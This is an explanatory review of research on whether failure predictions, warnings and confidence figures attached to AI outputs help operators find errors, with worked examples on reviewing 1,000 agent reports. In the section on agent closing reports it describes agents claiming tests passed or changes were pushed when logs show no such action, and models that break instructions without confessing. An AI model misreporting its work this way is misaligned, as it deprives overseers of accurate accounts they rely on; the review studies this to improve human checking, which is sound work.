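# Do stated failure predictions change how people check AI outputs?

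## What a failure prediction is and how it is meant to work

A failure prediction is a plain-language statement, attached to an AI output, that describes a way the output is likely to be wrong. It is addressed to the operator, the person who must accept, check, correct or reject the output. Developers can write these predictions after testing a system, or the AI system can generate them with its answer. A prediction is meant to help the operator look in the right place, find the error and act on it. Much of the evidence on whether operators do this comes from simulated or older AI systems, and some comes from computer warnings that predate those systems, so it is evidence about people more than about current models.

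### One citation and three notices

In 2025 a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, the firm representing the AI company Anthropic in a copyright suit, asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to format a citation to an article. Claude returned the correct link, volume, page numbers and year, but a false title and author (Dyos, *Lawyer admits ‘embarrassing’ mistake after Anthropic’s Claude made up a source*, 2025). The firm's manual citation check missed the error, and the citation went into an expert report in the case.

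Suppose the citation had arrived with one of these notices underneath:

- General warning: "AI can make mistakes. Check important information."
- Confidence figure: "Confidence: 92%."
- Failure prediction: "The title and author may not belong to the linked article. Open the link and compare both with its first page."

The lawyer learns from the general warning that errors are possible, which is true of everything the system produces. Following it literally would mean checking every element of every output. Real notices of this kind vary in how much information they add. In 2023 ChatGPT's pages carried the line "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The software developer Willison called this clearly inadequate in *ChatGPT should include inline tips*, partly because the chatbot would also invent new details to support its first error. OpenAI's help page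 *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* also lists typical errors, including fabricated citations, but a reader still cannot tell which part of a given answer to check.

If the confidence figure is accurate, about 8 in 100 citations with that score contain an error, and a lawyer with fifty citations can check the lowest-scoring ones first. But the figure doesn't show whether an error is more likely in the page numbers or the author's name. Someone who opened the link would have found a real article with the right year and pages, and could easily have stopped checking there.

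With the failure prediction, the lawyer knows which elements are suspect and what to compare them with, so the check takes a minute. If the prediction is wrong, the lawyer wastes that minute and perhaps checks the page numbers less carefully than necessary.

The closest earlier idea in research is the "behavior description", which *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) defines as details of how an AI performs on a subgroup of cases. One of the paper's examples is a captioning system that often describes mountain climbing as skiing. In the paper, descriptions are meant to be short, to cover only common or serious failures, and to help people decide whether and how to override the AI. A failure prediction is more specific because it concerns the output in front of the operator rather than a type of case.

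Developers often cannot fix a failure even when they know it is likely, according to Cabrera and colleagues, because repairing one failure can cause unrelated ones and the necessary training data may be expensive or hard to get. The security researcher Lorrie Cranor, in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008), relays the advice of warnings experts that a warning is a last resort, for hazards that designers cannot remove. By that standard, the prediction about the citation is hard to justify, since a system with web access could open the link and make the comparison itself. Predictions are easier to justify when the operator has something the system lacks, such as the original invoices.

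### From the statement to a changed decision

For a failure prediction to help, the operator has to notice it and doubt the output as a result. The operator then has to check the output, which here means comparing it with something independent. Finally, the operator has to find the error and change the decision because of it.

Most of this chain follows *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people handle plausible falsehoods from chatbots. The review separates skepticism (recognizing that a response may be inaccurate or need verification), verification (checking it against other sources) and reliance (whether the response affects the decision). It also separates attempted from successful verification, because a person can check and still miss the error. The step of noticing comes from older work on safety warnings. Conzola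 and Wogalter (2001) organized research on workplace warnings into a sequence from attention through comprehension, beliefs and motivation to behavior. Cranor built on that sequence for computer security and cautioned that people skip steps and repeat them.

Each link can break while the others would have held.

**Noticing.** In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) ran what looked like a shopping study with 60 people and sent them counterfeit Amazon and eBay emails. Ten used a browser that showed a small warning box on the counterfeit sites the emails linked to. The box could take five seconds to appear, and anyone already typing closed it by accident. Six of the ten missed it at least once, and two missed it both times. Nine entered personal information, the same number as among ten people who got no warning.

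Asking people afterwards what they saw is an unreliable way to measure this link. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 79.1% of the participants who had seen a disclosure of the chatbot's persuasive intent recalled it, but 29.5% of the control group reported seeing an AI label that nobody had shown them. That much false recall is a reason to doubt self-reports, although the second figure can't be used directly to correct the first because the two questions concerned different labels.

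People also read warnings without believing them. In the browser study, all but three of the participants who ignored a warning said they did not trust it. Some had seen similar warnings on sites they considered safe.

Checking an AI's answer has to mean comparing it with something independent, because questioning the AI can feel like a check without revealing any errors. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the answers of a chatbot based on GPT-4, an older model, and logged how 77 people responded. In a quiz about surviving on the moon and similar situations, nine people paused for a long time, then typed and deleted text in the chat window. They put their objections to the chatbot ("But there is no air on the moon?") and then went along with its answers. One wrote that it had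 talked them out of a disagreement. The researchers read this as doubt without any move to an outside source. The group is small, and this interpretation rests on mouse and keyboard logs and what participants wrote afterwards.

**Finding the error.** People can check an output and still miss the error, as happened with the law firm's citation check. In the browser study, four people examined the web address after the warning appeared and judged it genuine. One of them took "amazonaccounts" for a real Amazon address. They looked in the right place but didn't know how to recognize a fake address.

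Finding an error doesn't always change the decision that depends on it. A reviewer may correct an invoice date that is a year off but keep the late fee that the AI calculated from it. Doubt can also leave a decision unchanged when people have no way to check the AI's output. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to side with them. Some saw a banner that read "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The banner lowered trust in the chatbot but did not reliably change how right people thought they were. The estimated reduction was 0.08 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 0.19 to an increase of 0.03, so a small benefit is still possible. Participants had no document that could show whether they were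 in the right, so the banner could only work by making them doubt the chatbot.

Cabrera and colleagues tested behavior descriptions on 225 online workers, using a mock AI with preset answers. In one task, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For some reviews they read that the AI was only 20% accurate on that type, yet their accuracy on the reviews with descriptions did not improve. The researchers suggest that people knew the AI was probably wrong but did not know whether to override it. Because the task had only two possible answers, anyone who reversed the AI's answers on those reviews would have been right 80% of the time, but it seems that people did not work out from the accuracy figure what to do. Cranor describes the same problem in security, where a user can understand that a hazard exists and still be unsure what to do, so a good warning includes specific instructions.

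The decision can also change without any checking. An operator who distrusts AI in general may reject an output outright, and will sometimes reject a correct one. A changed decision is therefore poor evidence that anyone checked. This limits what most existing studies can show, because they measured reliance but not the earlier steps in the chain.

### Reliance, precision and recall

Reliance means letting the AI's output determine the decision. Liu and colleagues distinguish reliance, an action that an observer can record, from trust, which is an attitude. Overreliance is reliance on an output that is wrong. Appropriate reliance means using the output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a similar definition, in which people tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. An operator who rejects every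 output avoids overreliance but gets no benefit from the AI.

Agreement with the AI is only a rough measure of reliance, because an operator who would have written the same wrong date unaided also agrees with it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures that avoid this problem. For both, researchers record a person's answer before showing the AI's advice. They can then count how often people switch to the advice or, for numerical answers, measure how far people move toward it.

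Flagged outputs are those that carry a failure prediction. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that contain an error, and recall is the share of all errors that fall in flagged outputs. For example, in the study by Cabrera and colleagues, which used a mock AI, each participant saw 30 items, of which 10 belonged to types that the researchers had chosen for descriptions. The AI was wrong on 7 of those 10 and on 1 of the other 20. If the descriptions are treated as flags, precision was 70% (7 of 10) and recall was 87.5% (7 of 8). Real predictions may have much lower precision or recall, and an operator who sees only the flags cannot tell how many errors the unflagged outputs contain.

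### A thousand reports

A numerical example helps compare ways of using predictions. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, delivers 1,000 reports, of which 100 contain a serious error. A reviewer has time to check 300 and picks them at random. On average, 30 of those contain an error, and the reviewer catches 80% of them, or 24.

The other 76 errors get through. Of these, 70 sit in reports that the reviewer never opened, and 6 in reports that the reviewer checked and passed. The calculation has two factors:

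errors found = errors in the checked reports × chance that a check finds an existing error = 30 × 0.8 = 24

A failure prediction can affect either factor. If it only helped the reviewer see where to look within each report, and did so perfectly, the reviewer would find 30 errors in the same random 300 reports. If it only helped the reviewer choose reports, and all 100 faulty ones were among the 300 chosen, the reviewer would find 80. With these figures, most of the possible gain comes from choosing which reports to open. A lawyer who checks every citation anyway can gain only from knowing where to look in each one. The example also assumes that the last step, correcting the errors found, never fails.

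### How a statement can do harm

A statement that operators ignore can still do harm. The reviewer still finds 24 errors, but the organization that attached the statement may believe it has dealt with the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that warning labels may offer a false sense of protection in this way. An ignored statement can also make people less likely to heed other messages. Cranor warns that frequent alerts about minor hazards may lead people to ignore similar alerts about severe ones. This is a form of habituation, in which people respond less to a message after seeing it repeatedly.

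A failure prediction can also make people careless about everything it does not mention. Cabrera and colleagues report that people who saw descriptions of the AI's weak spots relied on it more for the remaining items. The statistical support for this is thin. On those items, accuracy with descriptions was clearly higher than with no AI, but in the bird-identification task it did not differ significantly from accuracy with the AI's answers alone. Extra reliance was also nearly harmless in that experiment, because the AI was right on 19 of the 20 items without a description. Where predictions miss many errors, extra reliance can make people overlook more errors than the predictions help them find. For example, a reviewer who would find 24 errors without predictions finds only 19 if the predictions lead to five more being found in the flagged reports and ten more being missed elsewhere.

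## Producing predictions accurate enough to act on

A failure prediction helps a reviewer choose which outputs to check only if the outputs it flags are wrong more often than the rest. It helps the reviewer find an error within an output only if it correctly identifies that error. Developers can produce such predictions by counting past errors for each type of case, by training a second model on the first model's mistakes, or by having the AI report on its own work.

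### Counting errors by type of case

Suppose a company uses an AI system to copy dates and amounts from invoices. A developer takes a few thousand past outputs and pays someone to find the correct values. The developer sorts the invoices by features visible before anyone checks the output, such as handwriting, language or supplier, and counts the errors in each group. If the system misread the date on 20 of 100 handwritten invoices and on very few printed ones, the developer can add a warning that the date may be wrong to every new handwritten invoice.

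Counting errors gives only a rate, and people who see only a rate may not know what to do with it, as in the hotel-review task of Cabrera and colleagues. To write a prediction that an operator can use, someone also has to read the wrong outputs and work out what they have in common, for example that the system confuses a handwritten 1 with a 7.

Establishing the correct values takes most of the effort. Small groups also give imprecise estimates. With 20 errors in 100 invoices, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 13% to 29%. With 2 errors in 10, it runs from about 3% to 56%, which is too wide to tell a serious weakness from ordinary performance.

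Searching through many groups will also turn up some that look error-prone only by chance. If a system has a 10% error rate in every group and a developer examines 100 groups of 20 outputs each, about four groups will show an error rate of 25% or more. A prediction written for one of those groups would be a false alarm nine times in ten, no better than one attached at random. The developer can guard against this by choosing groups using one batch of outputs and measuring their error rates again on another, but this requires even more labeled outputs.

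Even a well-measured error rate can't show which invoices in a group will have errors. If the system gets the date wrong on a fifth of handwritten invoices, and every handwritten invoice carries a warning about the date, four in five of those warnings are false alarms. The method also misses errors that occur evenly across groups and errors tied to features that nobody recorded. The rates go out of date when the developer updates the system or suppliers start sending different invoices.

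### Training a second model on the first one's mistakes

A program can search for the error-prone groups instead. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) first trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict from census data whether a Californian earned more than $80,000. It was right for 80% of the people in the test data.

The researchers then replaced each person's income label in the training data with a label recording whether the forest had classified that person correctly. They trained a single decision tree on these labels, which sorts cases through a series of questions about features such as age, education and hours worked. The forest had erred on only 10% of its training data, so a tree that never predicted an error would have been 90% accurate but useless. The researchers therefore trained the tree on equal numbers of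 cases that the forest had classified correctly and incorrectly. Their best tree was 66% accurate.

Suppose the tree correctly sorts 66% of the forest's errors and 66% of its correct answers. Among 1,000 new people, the forest would get 200 wrong. The tree would flag 132 of those errors and 272 correct answers, so about one flag in three would be right. If the forest got only 100 wrong, the same tree would flag 66 errors and 306 correct answers, and fewer than one flag in five would be right. So as the underlying system improves, an error predictor whose accuracy stays the same raises more false alarms for each error it finds.

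Rarer errors also require more labels. If a system errs once in a hundred outputs, collecting 1,000 mistakes to learn from takes 100,000 labeled outputs. This particular tree learned from mistakes the forest made on its own training data, which may be a weakness. The forest erred half as often there as on new people, and it may have made different kinds of mistakes. Using fresh cases would avoid this problem but require more labeling. No amount of labeling helps with errors that look like correct outputs on every feature the second model can use.

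The finished tree had 517 nodes, which makes 259 final groups if every question has two answers. The researchers thought the path through the tree would overwhelm participants, so they instead showed them how often the forest was right about people in the same group, labelled "AI Accuracy for similar individuals", next to the overall accuracy of 80%. This is closer to a confidence figure than to a failure prediction, because it doesn't show what makes an error likely in a given case.

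Behzad and colleagues recruited 272 US adults and put roughly 50 in each of five conditions. Everyone judged 10 practice cases and then 40 that counted toward a bonus, and learned after each case whether they had been right.

| What participants saw besides the person's details | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no AI) | 0.780 |
| The AI's answer | 0.790 |
| The AI's answer, after a notice that it is right 80% of the time | 0.796 |
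| The AI's answer and its accuracy for similar people, from the tree | 0.815 |
| The AI's answer and its confidence score | 0.825 |

Only the groups with the tree's figures or the confidence scores did significantly better than the group without AI, and the gains were small. The AI was wrong on 8 of the 40 cases, so anyone who copied all its answers would have scored 0.80. The two best groups beat that score by at most one case.

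The results for those eight errors are more informative when split by the two kinds the researchers picked. For half of the errors, the confidence score and the tree's figure were both below 80%, which correctly signaled trouble. For the other half, both were above 80%, which wrongly suggested that the AI was right. Compared with seeing the AI's answer alone, the odds that a participant agreed with the AI on the correctly signaled errors fell by about 45% with the tree's figures and 39% with confidence scores. On the misleadingly signaled errors, the odds rose by about 88% with the tree's figures and nearly tripled with confidence scores. This increase is a form of false reassurance, in which a statement makes a wrong output seem safe.

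Behzad and colleagues suggest that the tree's figures were slightly better than confidence scores at helping people decide when to trust the AI. But the two groups did not differ significantly on either half of the errors, and the confidence group had the higher average score. On this evidence, building the tree has no clear benefit for a developer who already has usable confidence scores.

Across all eight errors, neither kind of figure significantly changed how often people went along with a wrong answer. But the odds of agreeing with a correct answer roughly doubled in both groups, so the better scores seem to come mostly from people overriding the AI less when it was right. The researchers also chose the half-and-half split, so the experiment shows how people respond to good and bad signals but not how often this tree would have given each.

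### Asking the AI how likely it is to succeed

A developer can ask an AI system for an estimate without labeling any errors, but needs labels to find out whether the estimate is useful. Such estimates can fail in two ways. The agent may be overconfident, for example succeeding only 60% of the time when it states 90% confidence. A developer with its track record can correct for this by reading 90% as 60%. The agent may also be equally confident about the tasks it fails and the tasks it completes, in which case adjusting its estimates doesn't help a reviewer decide which reports to check first.

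AUROC measures how well confidence scores rank tasks. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties on 100 programming tasks that require changes across several files. Three models, since superseded, wrote the solutions. Another agent built on the same model then estimated the chance that each solution was correct. It could read the code but not run tests. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its solutions a 73% chance of being correct on average, but 35% were. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. The AUROC was 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 respectively, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For choosing what to check, this poor ranking is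 a worse problem than the overconfidence.

The timing of the question made some difference. Estimates made before the work began, when the agent had only the task and the existing code, ranked the tasks a little better for all three models (0.62, 0.53 and 0.64), but with 100 tasks the differences were not significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewing agent from how hard the task is. When the researchers asked partway through the work, the agent's confidence usually fell as it went on, but by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones.

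Asking several models doesn't obviously help either. Before the work began, all three models made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced its overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to 0.30, but its estimates fell about equally for good and bad solutions. A standard statistical correction of the original estimates reduced the gap to 0.01. For the other two models, confidence fell more on the bad solutions, which is what a reviewer needs, but these differences were not significant. The bug search raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

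The bug search also produces text, which may matter more than the probability for failure predictions. In one task, a programmer needed a book catalog to return an additional identifier. The ordinary review gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line fix that added the identifier to a list of fields. The bug-seeking review gave it 25% and included the objection that a separate function assembled the response and would still leave the identifier out. The fix failed. A programmer could have checked that objection by reading one function. However, the study scored the probabilities, not the text, and one example can't show how often the bugs named in such reviews are real.

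Other studies also find that models are overconfident, but report somewhat better ranking. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, but most ranked their successes above their failures better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family. Showing models their earlier failures made some less overconfident and left others unchanged.

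Some models overestimate their chance of success much more than others. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their chance of success on command-line tasks before they took any action. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41.

Training can improve these estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, worked with a small older model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simulated household tasks, text games and online shopping. At every step the agent stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed, and training rewarded the statement according to how the attempt ended:

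reward = 1 − (confidence − outcome)²

Here the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Stating the true chance of success gives the highest average score under this rule. If an attempt has a 30% chance of success, a stated confidence of 0.3 scores 0.79 on average, while 0.9 scores 0.43.

On recorded attempts, training raised the AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85, depending on the environment. A rule that used only step number and output length reached 0.79–0.86, so the trained agent's confidence could partly reflect how long an attempt had been running. After Hathidara removed the influence of both, the trained agent still scored 0.63–0.81, while the untrained one was near chance.

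In live runs, the trained agent's confidence mainly distinguished tasks it would fail from tasks it would complete. It was much worse at distinguishing failed from successful attempts at the same task. For a reviewer, the trained confidence therefore resembles an error rate for a type of case, because it identifies hard tasks better than it identifies the particular outputs that went wrong. The method also requires many attempts with known outcomes and the ability to retrain the model, which most companies that buy an AI system lack.

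### Having the AI report what went wrong

The simplest way for a model to report a likely failure is to decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an autumn 2026 test of factual recall by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often models give a wrong answer instead. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of questions a model answered wrongly, as a share of all those it answered wrongly, answered partially or declined. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

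Knowing more facts does not guarantee a low rate. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, and had a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description suggests, the model gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions, or roughly 70% of those it did not get right. An operator can therefore be mildly reassured when one leading model answers instead of refusing, but should not be when another does. The test covers short factual questions, so it gives little guidance on long reports or programming work.

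*How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a model to report its failures in more detail. The model first answers as usual. In response to a further message, it then writes a "confession", in which it lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer.

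In one of OpenAI's examples, a model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence but did not get the counts right. It then wrote in its confession that it had not met the requirement and that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words. With little rewording, that statement becomes a failure prediction an operator can check by counting words.

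OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. Those cases include ones where the model behaved well, so the share of violations it failed to confess is higher. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half the cases, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

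According to OpenAI, nearly all the missed violations happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realize it had made a mistake. This seriously limits failure predictions. Confessions work best when the model has information about its own violation, such as a skipped step, but the false author in the lawyer's citation could easily be a mistake the model would not recognize. The design assumes that penalizing admissions would make a model admit less. OpenAI's comparison does not test that assumption because it used a model trained without confessions.

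Agents without special training write closing reports that contain little to help an operator find errors. Using 5,851 real programming sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with logs of what the agents did. The typical session had 59 recorded actions, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven.

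Reports can reasonably be short, since nobody wants to read a list of 59 actions. But an operator could not have used a short report as a sign of trouble, because reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions. When an agent departed from its original plan, its report also tended to resemble the plan more than the work it had done.

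Some claims had no support in the log. One report stated that all tests had passed, but the agent had only searched through test files. Another stated that the agent had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no such command. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36. They had drawn the sample evenly from different categories of verdict, so this figure can't be used as an estimate for reports in general. Their attempt to automate the judgment failed because the language model accepted many claims that the human coder rejected.

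Still, the comparison suggests a way to generate predictions with little effort. A program can look for claims about results and search the log for an action that could have established each one. If it finds none, it can attach a warning such as "According to the report, all tests pass, but the log contains no test run. Run the tests." Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose marking claims in this way. The check would miss a test that ran but tested the wrong thing, and the program would need to match claims to actions more reliably than their language model did.

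### Operators follow inaccurate reports too

In the income study, people agreed with wrong answers more often when a misleading figure supported those answers. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) reports something similar with a sentence instead of a figure. Its 155 online participants guided a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. Debris could push the robot off course when it drove itself, and a crater ended the mission. Participants could steer, hand control to the robot or abort at any time.

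The researchers produced the sentence by simulation. Before a mission, a program ran the robot's driving policy 100 times on that map. Each run earned 100 points for reaching the goal, and lost 100 for falling into a crater and 1 for every move. The program weighed the scores above zero against those below, converted the result to a number between −1 and 1, and gave that number one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good". The participant then read, for example, "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal".

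This method needs no record of past failures, but it needs a simulator that resembles the real conditions. The sentence also leaves out most of the information from the simulations. The same 100 runs could have shown which crater the robot usually fell into, and with a warning about that crater, the participant would have known where to take over.

Some participants received these informed reports, and others received sham predictions, which were labels the program picked at random. Everyone also completed missions with no report. Missions failed less often with informed reports than with no report. The effect size was a Cramér's V of 0.22, where 0 means no association and 1 means a complete one. For comparison, the difference between a robot that drove well and one that made half its moves at random had a V of 0.35.

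Participants also aborted more missions when they had a report, so part of the drop in failures may come from missions they gave up rather than rescued. An abort can still be a good outcome when the robot is expensive, and the payment scheme encouraged aborting because participants lost 5 points for a failure and only 3 for an abort.

The researchers left the random reports out of the test that produced the 0.22, so that test can't separate the value of accurate information from the effect of having any report on the screen. Their analysis of who was driving did include the random reports. People steered more themselves after reports of "bad" or "very bad" confidence than after more favorable ones, and they tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate. Following a random report can mean taking over from a robot that would have managed alone, or trusting one that is heading for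 a crater. People apparently did not, or could not, screen out inaccurate reports, so whoever produces the reports has to measure their accuracy first.

### A thousand reports with flags

The earlier example had 1,000 reports, of which 100 contained a serious error. Now suppose that the developer flags 200 reports and that 60 of them contain an error. Precision is 60 out of 200, or 30%. Recall is 60 out of 100, or 60%. The 800 unflagged reports include the other 40 with errors, so 5% of them contain an error.

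The reviewer checks 80% of the flagged reports and 10% of the unflagged ones and, as before, catches 80% of the errors in the reports they check.

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Reports with an error | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Reports checked | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Errors in the checked reports | 48 | 4 | 52 |
| Errors found | 38.4 | 3.2 | 41.6 |

With 240 checks, the reviewer finds 41.6 errors, compared with 24 from 300 random checks. If the reviewer uses the 60 saved checks on the remaining 40 flagged reports and 20 more unflagged ones, the total rises to 52.

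So a prediction can be wrong 70% of the time and still be very useful. How far precision can fall depends on the other numbers. With 200 flags and the same pattern of checking,

errors found = 8 + 112 × precision

where precision is a fraction, so that 30% is 0.3. The 240 checks match the 300 random ones when precision is about 14%. At 10% the flags are no better than random, and the reviewer finds 19.2 errors, exactly what 240 random checks would find.

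These figures also help in judging the agents' estimates of their own success. If confidence follows bell curves of equal width for sound and faulty reports, a system needs an AUROC of about 0.81 to place 60 of the 100 errors among the 200 reports it is least confident about. The best of the three reviewing agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested reached 0.58 with the ordinary prompt. At 0.58, the 200 flagged reports would contain about 28 errors, and the reviewer would find about 24 in 240 checks. That saves 60 checks but finds no more errors than random checking did. This is only a rough guide, because the agents in that study did a different job and failed far more often than one time in ten.

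Whether 30% precision is accurate enough to act on depends on how much harm a missed error does relative to the time a check takes. Checking a flagged report finds an error 24% of the time (0.3 × 0.8), so it is worthwhile when a missed error does more harm than losing the time of about four checks. For an unflagged report, the chance of finding an error is 4%, which raises the threshold to 25 checks. If a check takes ten minutes, the thresholds are about 42 minutes for a flagged report and a little over four hours for an unflagged one.

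So far, a flag has counted as correct if the report contains any error. But a prediction might direct the reviewer to the dates even though the mistake is in the total. If only 40 of the 60 correct flags name the actual error, and the reviewer of a flagged report checks only what the prediction names, the number of errors found drops from 41.6 to 28.8. Developers who measure precision should therefore also record whether each prediction named the actual error.

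## Choosing between a general warning and a named failure

With flags on 200 of the 1,000 reports, the reviewer in the last example found 41.6 errors in 240 checks. A general warning doesn't help the reviewer choose which reports to open. At best, the reviewer opens more of them or reads each one more carefully. The reviewer would need to check 520 reports at random to find the same number of errors.

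A general warning takes much less work to write than one that names a specific failure. A developer can write it without labeling any outputs, and it stays true after every update. If it made people noticeably more careful, many organizations could reasonably use it alone.

### What general warnings change

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a warning that most ChatGPT users have seen. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short case descriptions, each with two possible diagnoses. For each case, students chose a diagnosis, read feedback under ChatGPT's name that argued for the other one, and could then switch. The researchers randomly assigned students to read this feedback with or without the prominent line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

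Students switched at nearly the same rate with the warning (15.9%) as without it (15.3%). The odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 means no difference, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 2.59. Starting from 15.3%, that interval corresponds to switching rates from about 8% to about 32%. The warning could therefore have halved switching or doubled it, so "fail" is too strong a word for the result.

A second limitation is that the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so there was no clear error for the warning to help anyone find. A student's choice to switch or stay therefore doesn't show whether they overrelied on the chatbot or corrected it. The trial measured how much weight students gave to ChatGPT's opinion on an open question, not how the same warning would affect them when the advice is plainly wrong.

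Kıyak and colleagues explain the result by a floor effect: the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning could hardly lower their trust. The average weight of advice, which measures how far people move from their own answer toward the adviser's, was 0.15, compared with 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis of advice-taking. The comparison is rough because many advice studies ask for numerical estimates, where people can move part of the way, while these students could only switch or stay. An average of 0.15 also leaves some room for a warning to lower it. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with the chatbot, against 51% of those who didn't (p = 0.059). If that difference is real, the warning prompted some thought without changing decisions.

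A warning had more effect in a task where people could see the right answer themselves. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people played doctors looking for a fictional disease. They diagnosed pictured tissue samples by judging whether most of the cells were dark or light. For the first 60 samples, a simulated AI recommended a diagnosis. It was right on 50 and wrong on 10, all of which had a narrow majority of 60 to 40. The researchers then told participants that the AI was off, and participants judged 25 more samples alone.

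The table gives the share of wrong answers on the type of sample that the AI always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two equally sized subgroups.

| Experiment | What participants read about the AI | Wrong with the AI on | Wrong after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
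| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The first experiment, with 175 university students, tested framing. The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" messages contain the same information, and both round the true error rate of 16.7%. Vicente and Matute recommend that developers emphasize the AI's error rate, but the differences between the groups' error rates (13%, 20% and 29%) have less statistical support than their ordering suggests. In block-by-block comparisons, the only significant difference was between "20% wrong" and no information, in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. The two framings did not differ significantly in any block, so the results do not prove that "20% wrong" is the better message.

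Vicente and Matute also describe earlier experiments by Kim and Song, who found no difference between stating an AI's accuracy and stating its error rate. Either figure made people less willing to accept the AI's recommendations than no figure did. A developer who publishes an accuracy figure can word it as an error rate without any disadvantage, but there is little reason to expect the wording to have much effect.

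After the task, the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong. Those who had read nothing about its accuracy guessed 22% on average, which was closer to the truth than the other two groups' guesses, but they had followed its wrong advice most often. They had a fair idea of how often the AI failed but still missed many of its individual errors.

The second experiment left out the figures. All 198 online participants read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error, and half also read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased or wrong. On the samples where the AI erred, the warned participants made errors 17% of the time and the others 30%, and the difference between the groups across both phases was significant (p = 0.005). The warning did not obviously hurt performance on the other samples, where the two groups did about equally well, but the task was so easy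 that few people would reject a correct recommendation.

The benefit shrank when the researchers repeated the experiment with 243 people. While the AI was on, participants with the warning got 32% of the critical samples wrong and those without it 35%, not a significant difference. People who worked without any AI got 4% wrong, so even with a warning, the AI's advice led people to make about eight times as many errors as they would have alone. The groups without a warning had similar results in both experiments, but the error rate of the group with a warning nearly doubled in the second, and the researchers don't explain why. Weighted by group size, the two experiments together give error rates of about 24% with the warning and 32% without it, so a modest benefit seems most likely.

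Vicente and Matute put more emphasis on what happened after the AI was turned off. People who had worked with it kept making its characteristic error, but in the third experiment those who had been warned made it less often (15% against 24%). The warned group did not differ significantly from people who had never used the AI, while the unwarned group did, so the researchers conclude that the warning protected people from picking up the AI's bias. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the argument has the same gap as the one about framing. The second phase also included samples split evenly between dark and light cells, which have no right answer. In the first two experiments, the messages made no significant difference to how people judged these samples, which fits the result from the ambiguous medical cases.

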